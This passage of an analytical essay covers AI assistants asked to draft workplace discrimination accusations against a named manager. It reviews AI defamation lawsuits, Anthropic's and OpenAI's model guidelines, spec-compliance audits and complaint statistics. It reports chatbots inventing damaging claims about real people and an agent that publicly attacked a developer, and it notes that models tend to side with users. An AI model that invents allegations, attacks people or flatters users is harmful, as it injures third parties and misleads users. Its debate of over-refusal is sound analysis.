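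The developer's possible liability also depends partly on where the falsehood came from. Suppose a user invents a racist remark and asks for a post about it, and the assistant writes it up well without adding any claims. The developer has no way to check whether the remark was made. A lawyer might argue that the developer, like the college, aided publication. But Raimondo was at the protest and, according to witnesses, handed out the flyer herself. A developer usually doesn't know what a particular draft contains or whether the user ever posted it. In the United States, the developer could also try to rely on Section 230, which generally shields online services from liability for information that somebody else provided.

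Suppose the user's account is true, but the assistant adds that three other employees have complained about the manager. That claim came only from the model, so Section 230 looks like a weaker defence. The best-known lawsuits against AI companies concern invented statements like this one. By November 2025, people and businesses had filed at least six defamation cases in the United States over AI output, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

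In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial in one of the first defamation lawsuits over AI output. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* reports that OpenAI had worked to reduce invented facts and had warned users about them, and that Walters conceded he had suffered no harm. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case was too weak to reveal much about others. He also noted that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing these lawsuits.

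A July 2026 ruling in Delaware instead favored the plaintiff, though at an earlier stage. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he hadn't adequately alleged damage, publication to anyone else, or actual malice, which he must prove because both sides treat him as a public figure. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments and let the case continue.

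At this stage in Delaware, a claim only has to be possible and the court assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed Starbuck. One allegation was that Google's AI had generated text saying it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot's estimate of its own audience is poor evidence, especially when the chatbot is accused of making false statements, but Adams wouldn't rule out the figure before the two sides had exchanged evidence. She also declined to consider Google's warnings to users yet, because the court had no record of what they contained or who saw them.

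Starbuck's letters to Google may matter more. He says he wrote to its legal department twice before the tools made any of the 22 statements. If the people responsible knew about the falsehoods and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew ChatGPT was likely to make false statements about him. An accused person who finds that an assistant keeps repeating an invented allegation would therefore do well to tell the developer in writing.

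Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $100 million in another case, which could test what happens when the harm is easier to measure. The company says Google's AI search summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers then cancelled contracts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. A month before the Starbuck ruling, the law firm Benesch wrote in *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) that plaintiffs in these cases were struggling.

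In all three cases, the AI gave the false statement directly to a reader who had no part in the events. A complainant who asks for a draft differs from those readers because she knows her own story and decides whether to publish. A developer could reasonably argue that she should have noticed an invented line in her own interview. That argument is much weaker if the assistant invents something outside her knowledge, such as an earlier tribunal ruling against the manager, and presents it as a research finding.

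## What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

A model's developer influences a draft accusation before the complainant or a court does, because it trains the model that answers her. The complainant can then delete an invented line from the draft, and if she leaves it in, a court may later decide who is liable. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published a long document about how they want their models to behave. Both documents are relevant to Dana's request for a LinkedIn post exposing Robert Cole as a racist.

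Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* dates from January 2026. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with Claude as the main intended reader, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI last revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), says Claude may fall short of the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

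### Anthropic's objection to defamatory claims

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists helping someone "make defamatory claims about real people" among the things Anthropic would be unhappy to see Claude do merely because a user asked. The same part of the constitution also lists the habits of an overcautious assistant, such as refusing because of unlikely harms, assuming the user has bad intentions, and adding unnecessary warnings. Defamation is not one of the few absolute limits Anthropic sets for Claude, such as never giving serious help with a biological weapons attack.

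Claude doesn't know whether the rule on defamation applies to Dana's post. The post would name Cole and hurt him, but it is defamatory only if its claim is false, and Claude can't tell whether Cole passed her over because of her race. The rule doesn't stop Claude from helping her say so if he did, but it does if she is mistaken or made the story up.

If Claude refused to help only with claims it knows to be false, the rule would almost never apply, because people who invent accusations don't usually say they have. Refusing to help with any claim that might be false would turn away nearly everyone with a complaint about a named person, including someone filling in an EEOC charge. Anthropic presumably doesn't want that, since it tells Claude not to help in a "refuse-if-in-doubt" way.

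It makes more sense to apply the rule to how far the draft goes beyond Dana's account. "Cole told me the firm needs someone who fits the client's image" reports only what she heard. "Cole blocks Black staff" claims much more, and Claude can see that without knowing what happened at the firm. This reading still fails in some cases. If Dana invented the remark, a draft that follows her account faithfully defames Cole. If Cole has turned down every Black applicant for ten years, a draft confined to what Dana witnessed leaves out his worst conduct.

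Anthropic leaves questions like this open on purpose because it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, which can't anticipate every situation. It keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would do serious harm, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm line. It also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

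A rule that Claude must attach a defamation warning to every complaint could go wrong in the same way. Dana would get the same warning whether she was writing to HR or posting publicly on LinkedIn, and she would soon learn to skip it.

Anthropic admits that relying on judgment makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. Two employees with the same story could get quite different drafts because one sounded calmer. Cole could not find out which kind of draft his accuser had received.

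### A story that Claude cannot check

Claude usually can't verify what users tell it about themselves or their reasons. Anthropic still wants it to consider this context, partly because even an unverified reason can make an innocent reading of a request more or less likely. Context can also shift responsibility to the user, who bears at least part of the blame for any harm if they lied to get Claude's help. Claude has behaved reasonably if it made sensible use of the information it had, even if that information later proves false.

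That seems right for an invented accusation. A solicitor who writes a letter based on a client's convincing lie has not lied. But shifting the blame to Dana doesn't help Cole, who loses the same clients whoever is at fault.

The argument also works less well if Dana is honestly mistaken. In that case she gave Claude no false context, because she reported the remark correctly and only drew the wrong conclusion from it. Claude could see that her conclusion went beyond the remark, so she isn't solely responsible for the mistake, at least if Claude never pointed this out.

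Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and look for the best reply across all of them, because a model that answers so many people is in effect setting a policy. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they couldn't do much with the answer.

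Dana's request falls between these extremes, and applying the exercise to it requires estimating how many of the senders are right and how much harm a false accusation does. Anthropic describes the exercise mainly in terms of good and bad intentions, but with accusations, well-meaning people who have misread a manager's motive matter at least as much as liars.

Refusing everyone would not solve the problem, because Anthropic holds that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe and that excessive caution is as real a risk as causing harm. If Claude turned Dana away, she might miss the deadline for a sound complaint or write an angrier post by herself. Claude also shouldn't give her a weaker text than she asked for and pass it off as its best work, so if it leaves out the word "racist", it should tell her.

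### Words written for someone else to sign

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than many people set for themselves, and rules out even white lies. But the standard covers only sincere assertions, which are statements Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. It doesn't cover performative assertions, which both sides know aren't a direct expression of Claude's own views, such as a line in a persuasive essay a user requested.

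Claude therefore wouldn't be lying even if it drafted "Robert Cole is a racist" for Dana to sign. Whether it should write those words depends on the harm they could do to Cole, not on the honesty rules.

The honesty rules do apply to what Claude tells Dana directly. "You have a strong case" is a sincere assertion, and so is an estimate of what a tribunal might award. Claude would break these rules if it gave Dana the kind of inflated figures that employment lawyers complain about, even if the grievance itself were acceptable.

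Some sentences in a draft are harder to classify, such as one citing a tribunal ruling against Cole's firm that Claude invented. The sentence is in Dana's voice, but an assertion is performative only if both she and Claude know that Claude isn't vouching for the content, and here Dana doesn't know that. So the sentence should count as sincere, and the same goes for any statute or ruling that Claude cites on her behalf.

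Anthropic explains its stricter standard for uninstructed output by comparing it to how we judge people. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions.

This standard may protect Cole more than the rule on defamation does, because Claude can apply it without knowing who is telling the truth. Dana asked for the word "racist", but not for "a sustained pattern of exclusion" or a second allegation about age. If Claude chooses to add either one, it needs a better reason than making the document look thorough. An instruction to "make it as strong as you can" doesn't change much, because it doesn't request any particular new charge. If nobody told the matplotlib agent to attack Scott Shambaugh, the stricter standard would apply to its entire post.

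### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI relies more on ranking instructions. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules in a conversation. "System" rules set by OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default.

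The 2025 version told the model to assume best intentions. Outside a limited set of prohibited areas, it should almost never refuse or question a user's motives. The model shouldn't help someone who clearly wants to shoplift, but it also shouldn't try to draw out a user's intentions just so it can refuse.

So the assistant shouldn't ask Dana whether she wants revenge, but it may ask what Cole said just before the remark, because her answer would improve the draft. Both questions can feel the same to someone who is upset, so the wording matters. "Why do you want to post this?" sounds as if she has to justify herself before she gets help, while "Who else was in the room?" is a question any decent editor would ask.

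That version also had a user-level default against gratuitous abuse, which users could override, for example by asking for a comic roast. This permission seems worse when the target is a private person who knows nothing about the conversation. If Dana types "insult him as harshly as you can", she has lifted the default, and only higher-ranking rules still protect Cole.

A rule against abuse mostly governs tone. A polite post falsely stating that Cole had rejected five Black applicants would contain no abuse, but it would hurt him far more than calling him a "pompous fool".

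OpenAI came closer to Cole's problem in its 2025 list of risks, which mentioned a model spreading "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that social media might amplify. It classed this as an execution error, meaning the model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. That category covers an invented tribunal ruling but not Dana's own mistake, because the model would be doing exactly what she asked. Still, two of the remedies OpenAI listed would help her as well. The model can express uncertainty and give her the information she needs to make her own decision.

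The ranking also matters if Dana reaches the model through her employer's HR portal. The employer, or the company that built the portal, then gives developer-level instructions, which outrank hers. Those instructions could limit the tool to internal grievances, so that it would turn down a LinkedIn post however she phrased the request. Anthropic also lets businesses restrict Claude, but wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Dana would need to know that, because she is complaining about the firm that set up the tool.

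### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the spec built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer thezvi found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. The chain of command remains, and users can still explicitly override user-level principles.

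OpenAI changed its description of the root rules' purpose, which, according to thezvi, now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of applicable laws. Defamation is against the law in most countries, so this might lead a model to protect Cole. But the model would first have to determine that the accusation was false, which is also a problem with Anthropic's rule.

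Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains the default, but users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks a person wants to hear. Dana has asked for a post from her point of view, so a one-sided draft is legitimate. If she then asks whether she would win at a tribunal, the model should answer objectively, because she hasn't asked for a one-sided answer to that question.

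The revised Spec also discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. A sensible way to apply this to Dana's post would be for the assistant to mention that clients will see it and that she can't fully take it back, then write it if she still wants it.

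Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says it waives the fee only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family and has to report that it failed. A model told to "do whatever it takes to get Cole fired" shouldn't invent a witness either, though the airline case is simpler because the model itself would be telling the lie.

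Clubic also describes how the model should protect other people's secrets. In one example, a user's friend has recently stopped drinking, and the model writes his birthday invitation without mentioning it. Dana's coworker may have spoken in confidence about Cole. Dana is free to quote the comment, but the coworker could lose their job if the post identifies them, so the assistant should check before including the coworker's name.

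Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises "care" as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Cole is one of them, but so are any colleagues he may have turned down unfairly.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. False premises and unsupported ones call for different replies. Dana's belief about Cole's motive has some support, but not enough to state it as fact, so a model should treat it as unproven rather than false.

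thezvi criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about hard cases. The airline fee is open to that criticism. A more useful example would have a user who sincerely believes a damaging claim, has some evidence for it, and wants to publish more than the evidence supports.

### Rules for the user

Both companies also have usage policies, which apply to customers rather than to the models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". Anthropic's September 2025 policy also prohibits harassing people.

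A ban on defamation is just as hard to apply here as in the constitution, but a company can enforce it later, when a tribunal or court may have examined the accusation. If it found that Dana had invented the remark, OpenAI could close her account without having had to guess whether she was telling the truth when she asked for help. That would do little for Cole's reputation, and somebody would have to tell OpenAI, which can't normally see where users post their drafts.

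### Where the two models might part ways

Claude and ChatGPT should often treat Dana the same way. Under both documents, they should help her write her complaint, ask about gaps in her account, and add no facts of their own. The table gives a plausible reading of how each company's rules apply when she asks for more than that.

| Dana's instruction | Under Anthropic's rules | Under OpenAI's rules |
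|---|---|---|
| "Call him a racist, and no caveats" | Claude weighs her wishes against the harm to Cole, and tells her if it softens the wording | Her explicit wording carries more weight, unless a higher rule on law or harm applies |
| "Make him sound as pathetic as possible" | Claude may object to cruelty towards a private person | She can explicitly lift the default against abuse |
| "Add whatever makes the case stronger" | New allegations would be uninstructed output and need good grounds | The model should serve her goal without inventing facts |
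| "Post it without showing me" | Publishing does more direct harm than drafting, so Claude should be more careful | The model should act only within limits she has agreed to |

The first two rows show the biggest difference. OpenAI is reluctant to let a model overrule an explicit instruction based on the model's own view of what is good for society, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Anthropic asks Claude to form an overall judgment, in which harm to someone outside the conversation can outweigh a user's wishes. thezvi describes this as a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character.

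Anthropic's approach probably gives Cole more protection from a harsh post, but OpenAI's lets Dana find out what she is entitled to ask for. If Claude misjudges her, she may never learn which detail of her message led to that. The difference could be small in practice, because OpenAI also asks its model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and deciding what is foreseeable takes a lot of judgment.

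The last row changed in the October 2026 revision, which moved the rule on controlling side effects (the unintended consequences of a model's actions) from root to user level. An explicit instruction can therefore relax it, so Dana could in principle tell the assistant to stop warning her and just publish.

### Checking models against the documents

A written rule protects people only if the model follows it. OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Model Spec, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gives early results and the prompts used.

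Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) built an automated audit in *SpecEval*. Their program breaks a developer's document into separate statements about behaviour and generates prompts to test each one. It collects the model's replies, and a language model judges whether each reply complies. The central test uses the developer's own model as the judge, so the developer can't easily blame a failure on an outsider's interpretation of its rules.

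The researchers audited 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found systematic inconsistencies, with gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent across developers. These models are old, and both documents have changed since, so the figures are of little use for predicting how Claude or ChatGPT would treat Dana today. A pass would also be weak evidence, because a model and a judge from the same company may miss the same problems. If both treat "a sustained pattern of exclusion" as normal language for a grievance, the audit will record no problem.

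*Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for weaknesses in the documents themselves. The researchers generated requests that forced a choice between two values, such as helping a user and protecting someone else, and gave them to 12 models from four developers. The models diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models violated OpenAI's document much more often in the cases where models disagreed. Some of the disagreement came from rules that were ambiguous or in conflict. A request like Dana's also forces a choice between two values, because helping her may harm Cole.

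An auditor could fairly easily check some of what the assistant did in Dana's case, such as whether it told her about anything it left out or questioned her motives in order to refuse. But no judge can tell from the conversation alone whether a reply contains "defamatory claims about real people." Even if the auditor had invented the dispute and so knew what Cole had done, a model that wrote the same careful draft for an honest Dana and a lying one would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

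## Whether to take the user's word: four policies compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave room for judgment when a user makes a damaging claim that the model can't check. An assistant could respond to Dana's request in four ways. It could refuse to write about Robert Cole at all. It could write the LinkedIn post she asked for, including the word "racist". It could only correct a text she has written. Or it could help her fully, but separate in the draft what she observed, what the coworker told her, and what she infers about Cole.

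### Who gains and who pays for mistakes

| Policy | Who gains | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Cole, whether or not he discriminated | Complainants whose accusations are true |
| Write what she asks for | Dana in the short run, and equally a user who made the story up | Cole if she is wrong, and Dana if she can't prove all of it |
| Only correct her text | People who can already put a case together | People who can't, and Cole if her text overclaims |
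| Help fully, keeping observation, hearsay and inference apart | Complainants with an accurate account, and accused people who would otherwise face an inflated one | Cole if Dana invented the remark, and Dana if the truth is worse than she can show |

Refusing protects a manager who discriminated just as well as one who didn't, even though it can look neutral. Dana is an analyst and can write her own post, but a cleaner or driver who struggles with formal English, or anyone who can't pay a lawyer, would lose much more.

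The best defence of writing exactly what Dana asks for is that she is an adult who will sign the post herself, and she could write the same post in a word processor without objection. But the model, unlike a word processor, composes the sentences. Dana's request is one line long, so the model has to decide what a post "exposing" Cole contains, and any claim it adds to her account is one she didn't ask for.

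An assistant that only corrects text avoids this problem, since every allegation comes from the user, but it leaves every overclaim in place. Suppose someone types "Cole say firm need person who fit client image so he racist". The corrected version is "Cole said the firm needs a person who fits the client's image, so he is a racist." The grammar is now fine, but the inference after "so" is still weak.

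Rewriting can also change facts by accident. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, told language models to rewrite American financial complaints in different styles while preserving every fact. Two other models compared a sample with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of the sampled rewrites for changes that could affect the complaint's outcome, and the other flagged 11.7%. The sample came from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and changing someone's whole style is riskier than fixing their spelling. A current model would probably make fewer of these errors, but Dana should still compare the corrected text with her own.

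Keeping the kinds of statement apart is more work for both Dana and the assistant. The assistant has to ask how she knows each thing, and she has to answer when she may be too angry to want to. The resulting post is also less forceful than the one she had in mind.

### Dana's case for being believed

The argument for taking Dana at her word has three premises: discrimination is real and under-reported, people who complain often suffer for it, and disbelieving someone can itself be an injustice. If all three hold, an assistant that hesitates to help adds another obstacle for people who already face several.

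The résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago is good evidence that discrimination is real, and it also suggests one reason people under-report it. A real applicant rejected this way would have heard nothing, and could not have known that the same résumé with a different name would have got a call.

Figures on reporting are harder to interpret. The EEOC (2026) received 269,755 inquiries at its field offices in the 2025 fiscal year, but only 88,201 new charges. Some people who inquired will have had no legal claim, and others may have resolved the problem at work, so the gap doesn't measure how many people were wronged and gave up.

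Under-reporting shouldn't make the assistant more confident that Dana's accusation against Cole is true. Discrimination can be common among employers without affecting a particular decision, and the true cases that nobody reports don't make the reported ones any more accurate. But under-reporting does make a refusal more harmful. If many wronged employees are already close to giving up, some of those the assistant turns away will never complain at all.

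The law firm NT Lakis reports that employees alleged retaliation in 42,301 EEOC charges in the 2024 fiscal year. That was 47.8% of all charges, down from 56.8% the year before, but retaliation was still the most common allegation for the seventeenth year in a row. Of the 94 discrimination lawsuits the EEOC filed in the 2025 fiscal year, 31 included a retaliation claim.

These figures count unproven allegations, so using them to prove that complainants tell the truth would be circular. But an employee doesn't need proof of retaliation to fear it. Dana still works at the firm and would be accusing her manager under her own name, which gives her a reason not to do it lightly. This is some evidence that she is sincere, but not that she has read Cole's motive correctly, since people can take risks for a mistaken belief. A user who has already left the firm has less to lose, so this reasoning supports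 her account less.

The claim about unjust disbelief comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who coined the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. One kind, testimonial injustice, occurs when a listener's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. If an HR manager discounts what Dana says because he thinks Black employees are quick to blame race, he wrongs her even if she is mistaken about Cole, because the injustice lies in his reason for discounting her word.

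An assistant that asks every complainant the same questions doesn't seem to do this. It doubts Dana's conclusion because of what she has told it, and would doubt a white colleague's conclusion on the same evidence. That is a strong objection, but a rule applied equally can still have unequal effects. Employers hold most of the evidence about motive, so a rule of "prove it or I won't write it" would stop far more complaints about discrimination than about unpaid wages. The assistant would also treat Dana unfairly if it helped freely with a complaint about a rude manager and became suspicious only when she mentioned race.

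Fricker's best-known example is Tom Robinson in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom an all-white jury convicts of rape because it won't believe his testimony. Robinson is the accused, and his accuser is lying. Testimonial injustice can therefore happen to either side, so the idea gives no general reason to prefer an accuser's word.

Dana's premises support relying on her for what she saw and heard, but not for Cole's motive or his other promotions, because she isn't a witness to those.

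### Cole's case for being heard

The right to be heard is an old principle of fair procedure, which lawyers call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Under it, nobody should be punished because of an accusation they had no chance to answer. Cole might have a short and complete answer that the assistant will never hear, for example that a panel of four made the choice and he voted for Dana.

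Dana can reply that this right binds whoever makes the decision, and that the assistant isn't deciding anything. Every complaint starts with one side's account. If complainants had to get the accused person's answer before writing anything down, few people could complain about someone they feared. This reply works for a grievance or an EEOC charge, where Cole or the firm will get to answer, but not for a LinkedIn post.

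Public naming can also do lasting harm. In the Oberlin case, an accountant projected the bakery's losses over 30 years. A ruling in Cole's favour might repair some of the damage, but he could wait years for it. According to an article on Mondaq, a five-day tribunal hearing in the London South region would most likely take place in 2029. If the firm were in that region and Dana published her post and filed a claim now, the word "racist" could stand next to Cole's name for about three years before a judge heard from him.

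Dana would have to wait those three years too, and the delay is one of the better reasons for going public. It would be harsh to tell people like Nina Cresswell, who had already gone to the police, to stay silent until an official body reaches a finding, which may never happen. A slow tribunal can justify publishing early, but Dana would know no more about why Cole chose someone else. She could publish his remark and the outcome now and leave out the claim that he blocks Black staff.

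Cole's remaining complaint is that AI makes the accusation more convincing without adding any evidence. Shin and colleagues call this a "presentation effect". In their data on financial complaints, the advantage of using AI remained after they controlled for the content of each complaint. They link the effect to psychological research suggesting that readers use clarity and fluency as shortcuts when they judge a text. If so, readers would find a well-written post about Cole more convincing than a clumsy one with the same facts.

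Priest's experiment gives a reason to worry less about style, at least when software makes the decision. Three AI systems chose remedies for complaints rewritten in 36 styles, imitating writers of different ages, education levels, places and social classes. The remedies were slightly more generous for styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people. But on new complaints, no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Priest also had a model change the facts of some complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money. All three systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changed facts than to changed style.

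Two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, still received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Most of this variation had little to do with the kind of person the text imitated, so it was closer to chance than to bias.

The two studies are compatible. Shin and colleagues tested people and kept the facts the same, so their experiments can't show how much weight readers give to style compared with facts. Priest tested machines, and compared different kinds of writer rather than rough drafts with polished ones. Neither study involved an accusation against a named person. Still, if human readers respond to facts even a fraction as strongly as Priest's systems did, adding one false allegation hurts Cole much more than improving Dana's prose does, and gives him more reason to object.

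### What "not upheld" means

It would help both sides to know what share of discrimination complaints are true. Official figures can't provide that.

The EEOC resolved 90,743 charges in the 2025 fiscal year, and 17.5% of them ended in "merit factor resolutions", or outcomes favourable to the person who complained. This category records outcomes rather than whether charges were true, so the other 82.5% were not necessarily false. According to Littler (2026), an employment law firm's annual review of the agency, merit factor resolutions include negotiated settlements, charges that people withdrew after receiving some benefit, and conciliations, whether or not they succeeded. Conciliation is an attempt to settle after the EEOC has found reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred.

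When a firm settles, nobody decides whether the accusation was true. Some employers pay to end a complaint they could have defeated, because fighting it would cost more. The 17.5% may therefore include some false accusations, and the rest includes some true ones, so the figure isn't even a minimum for the share that are true. Mediation doesn't determine whether an accusation was true either. In the same year, the EEOC resolved 7,929 charges through mediation, and complainants received almost $245.3 million in benefits without further investigation.

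A dismissed complaint hasn't been found false either. On its dismissal form, the EEOC states that it "makes no determination about whether further investigation would establish violations", and adds, "This does not mean the claims have no merit." The law firm Jackson Lewis says the agency revised its letters to make this clear to complainants. Older letters said the EEOC was unable to conclude that the information established a violation, which is easier to mistake for a verdict. Under the federal regulation *No cause determinations* (eCFR), the same caution applies even when the agency completes an investigation and finds no reasonable cause.

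This wording has a drawback for the accused. The form also states that the dismissal doesn't certify that the employer complied with the law. If the EEOC dismissed Dana's charge, the firm could say the agency had found nothing against it, but not that the agency had cleared it. Cole would be in much the same position, even if he had done nothing wrong.

Outcomes also depend on the agency's resources and priorities. According to Littler, the EEOC's staff fell from 2,170 to 1,809 during the 2025 fiscal year. It filed 94 lawsuits, roughly one for every thousand charges it resolved. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that only three of that year's lawsuits alleged discrimination based on race, colour or national origin, compared with 14 the year before and 27 the year before that. Charges on these grounds had been rising up to 2024. If a Black employee's charge didn't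 lead to a lawsuit in 2025, she can infer very little from that about the strength of her case.

In Britain, most discrimination claims never reach a judge. Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* covers cases that involve at least one claim of discrimination or whistleblowing. Of those that ended between January and March 2026, 85% did so without a hearing. Acas settled 2,156 of them, and claimants withdrew another 885. Of the disputes of this kind that workers brought to Acas in the last three months of 2025, 64% had not become tribunal claims when Acas published the figures.

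People withdraw claims because their case is weak, but also because they run out of money, find another job or can't face the wait, which is getting longer. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records 14,000 new claims by individuals between April and June, while tribunals finished only 6,100. About 70,000 were open at the end of June, 51% more than a year earlier. The bulletin gives no success rate for race claims, and such a rate would cover only the minority of cases that reached a decision.

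After hearing a claim, a tribunal may reject it without thinking that the complainant lied. It could accept that Cole made the remark about the client's image and still decide that he chose the colleague for his experience. Judges sometimes find that an accuser made things up, so the reasons in a particular case are worth reading. "Not upheld" on its own means that the complainant didn't establish the claim, so nobody has proved anything against Cole.

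### A threshold for helping

A simple model can show what the disagreement between Dana and Cole depends on. All the numbers in it are invented.

Let *p* be the share of accounts like Dana's that are accurate. Helping someone whose account is accurate does good *B*, helping someone whose account is inaccurate does harm *H*, and refusing counts as zero. The average result of helping is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is above zero when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

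| What the assistant writes | Benefit (*B*) | Harm (*H*) | Help if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal complaint | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| The public post Dana asked for | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| A carefully drafted public post | 9 | 15 | 0.63 |

The internal complaint does less harm than the posts because only the firm has to hear Cole's side. Careful drafting lowers Dana's benefit by one point, since a measured post attracts less attention. It also cuts the harm from 40 to 15, assuming that readers who can see which parts are inference will be slower to condemn Cole.

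Suppose 70% of such accounts are accurate. Helping with the internal complaint is then worth 5.5 points on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5), helping with the careful post is worth 1.8, and helping with the post as requested is worth −5. On these assumptions, the assistant should help Dana go public, but with the careful post instead of the one she first asked for.

With these numbers, the careful post scores higher than the requested one unless *p* is above about 0.96. Even if nine accounts in ten were accurate, the careful post would score 6.6 and the requested one 5. An assistant can therefore believe Dana almost completely and still have good reason to leave out "blocks Black staff".

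The internal complaint always scores higher than both posts, but only because the example assumes that the firm will investigate properly. If the firm tends to protect its managers, a complaint might be worth only 3 points to someone with an accurate account. At 70% accuracy, the average would fall to 0.6, and the careful post would be the better choice. The assistant would need to ask Dana how the firm has treated earlier complaints before recommending that she start with an internal one.

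### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows *p*. The EEOC's 17.5% doesn't measure accuracy, and using it as *p* would lead the assistant to refuse even internal complaints. The model's impression of Dana isn't a safe substitute either, because models often side with the user. Even a correct figure wouldn't show whether Dana in particular is right, because *p* describes a group of users, as in Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 people who send the same message.

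A single *p* also treats Dana's account as all accurate or all inaccurate, although some of its claims are much more likely to be true than others. She could be 95% likely to have reported the interview remark correctly, 50% likely to be right about Cole's motive, and 20% likely to be right that he blocks Black staff in general. With a threshold of 0.80, a public post can state the remark as fact, but not the other two claims.

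The best argument for keeping observation, hearsay and inference apart is that it lets the assistant help with the strong parts of an account without vouching for the weak ones. Readers will still connect the remark with the outcome and draw their own conclusion about Cole's motive, but they will know what that conclusion is based on, and Cole will know what he has to explain.

The model also adds together benefits and harms that fall on different people. If the assistant helps seven honest complainants and three mistaken ones, the average may look good, but the three people wrongly accused receive none of the benefit and never agreed to the risk, whereas Dana chose to complain. Someone who thinks this matters could count harm to a wrongly accused person twice. The threshold would then rise to 0.50 for the internal complaint, 0.77 for the careful post and 0.89 for the post Dana asked for.

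A defender of Dana could object that she didn't choose to be discriminated against either, and that refusing her also leaves an innocent person to bear a loss. This is a fair reason to question the doubling, but neither the objection nor the arithmetic can determine the right weight.

The assumption that a refusal counts as zero is the easiest to fault, because Dana can open another app, and some models will write almost anything. Suppose that only half of these accounts are accurate, so that the careful post does slightly more harm than good, averaging −3 points. The harsher post she originally wanted would average −15. If more than one in five of the people the assistant refuses get that harsher post somewhere else, refusing does more harm than helping carefully, even though *p* is well below the threshold.

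People can misuse this argument, because "someone else would do it anyway" could excuse almost any kind of help. It works here only because the careful post does less harm than the one it replaces, so it doesn't justify the assistant writing the harsher version. It also assumes that Dana will keep the careful wording, but she could easily delete "I believe" and publish the rest.

Careful drafting protects Cole least when the user invents an observation. If Dana made up the remark about the client's image, an assistant that sorts her statements by kind would put it among the strongest, in quotation marks and with the date she supplied. Asking who else was in the room might expose a careless liar. Refusing to help would be safer for Cole, but it would also turn away every honest complainant who was alone with a manager when he made such a remark.

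## One accusation drafted for an employer, an agency and the public

Suppose the assistant helps Dana fully but separates what she observed, what others told her and what she infers, because that policy helps honest complainants without inflating the case against the people they accuse. It asks her a few questions, then writes one version of the accusation for her employer, one for an agency or tribunal, and one for LinkedIn. Dana's case, including her answers, is hypothetical.

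### What to ask, and what can wait

Someone who has just lost a promotion may give up on a long questionnaire, so the assistant should first ask only for what it needs to write a first draft.

| Question | Dana's answer | Needed for a first draft? |
|---|---|---|
| When was the interview, and when did you hear the result? | 12 and 19 November 2026 | Yes |
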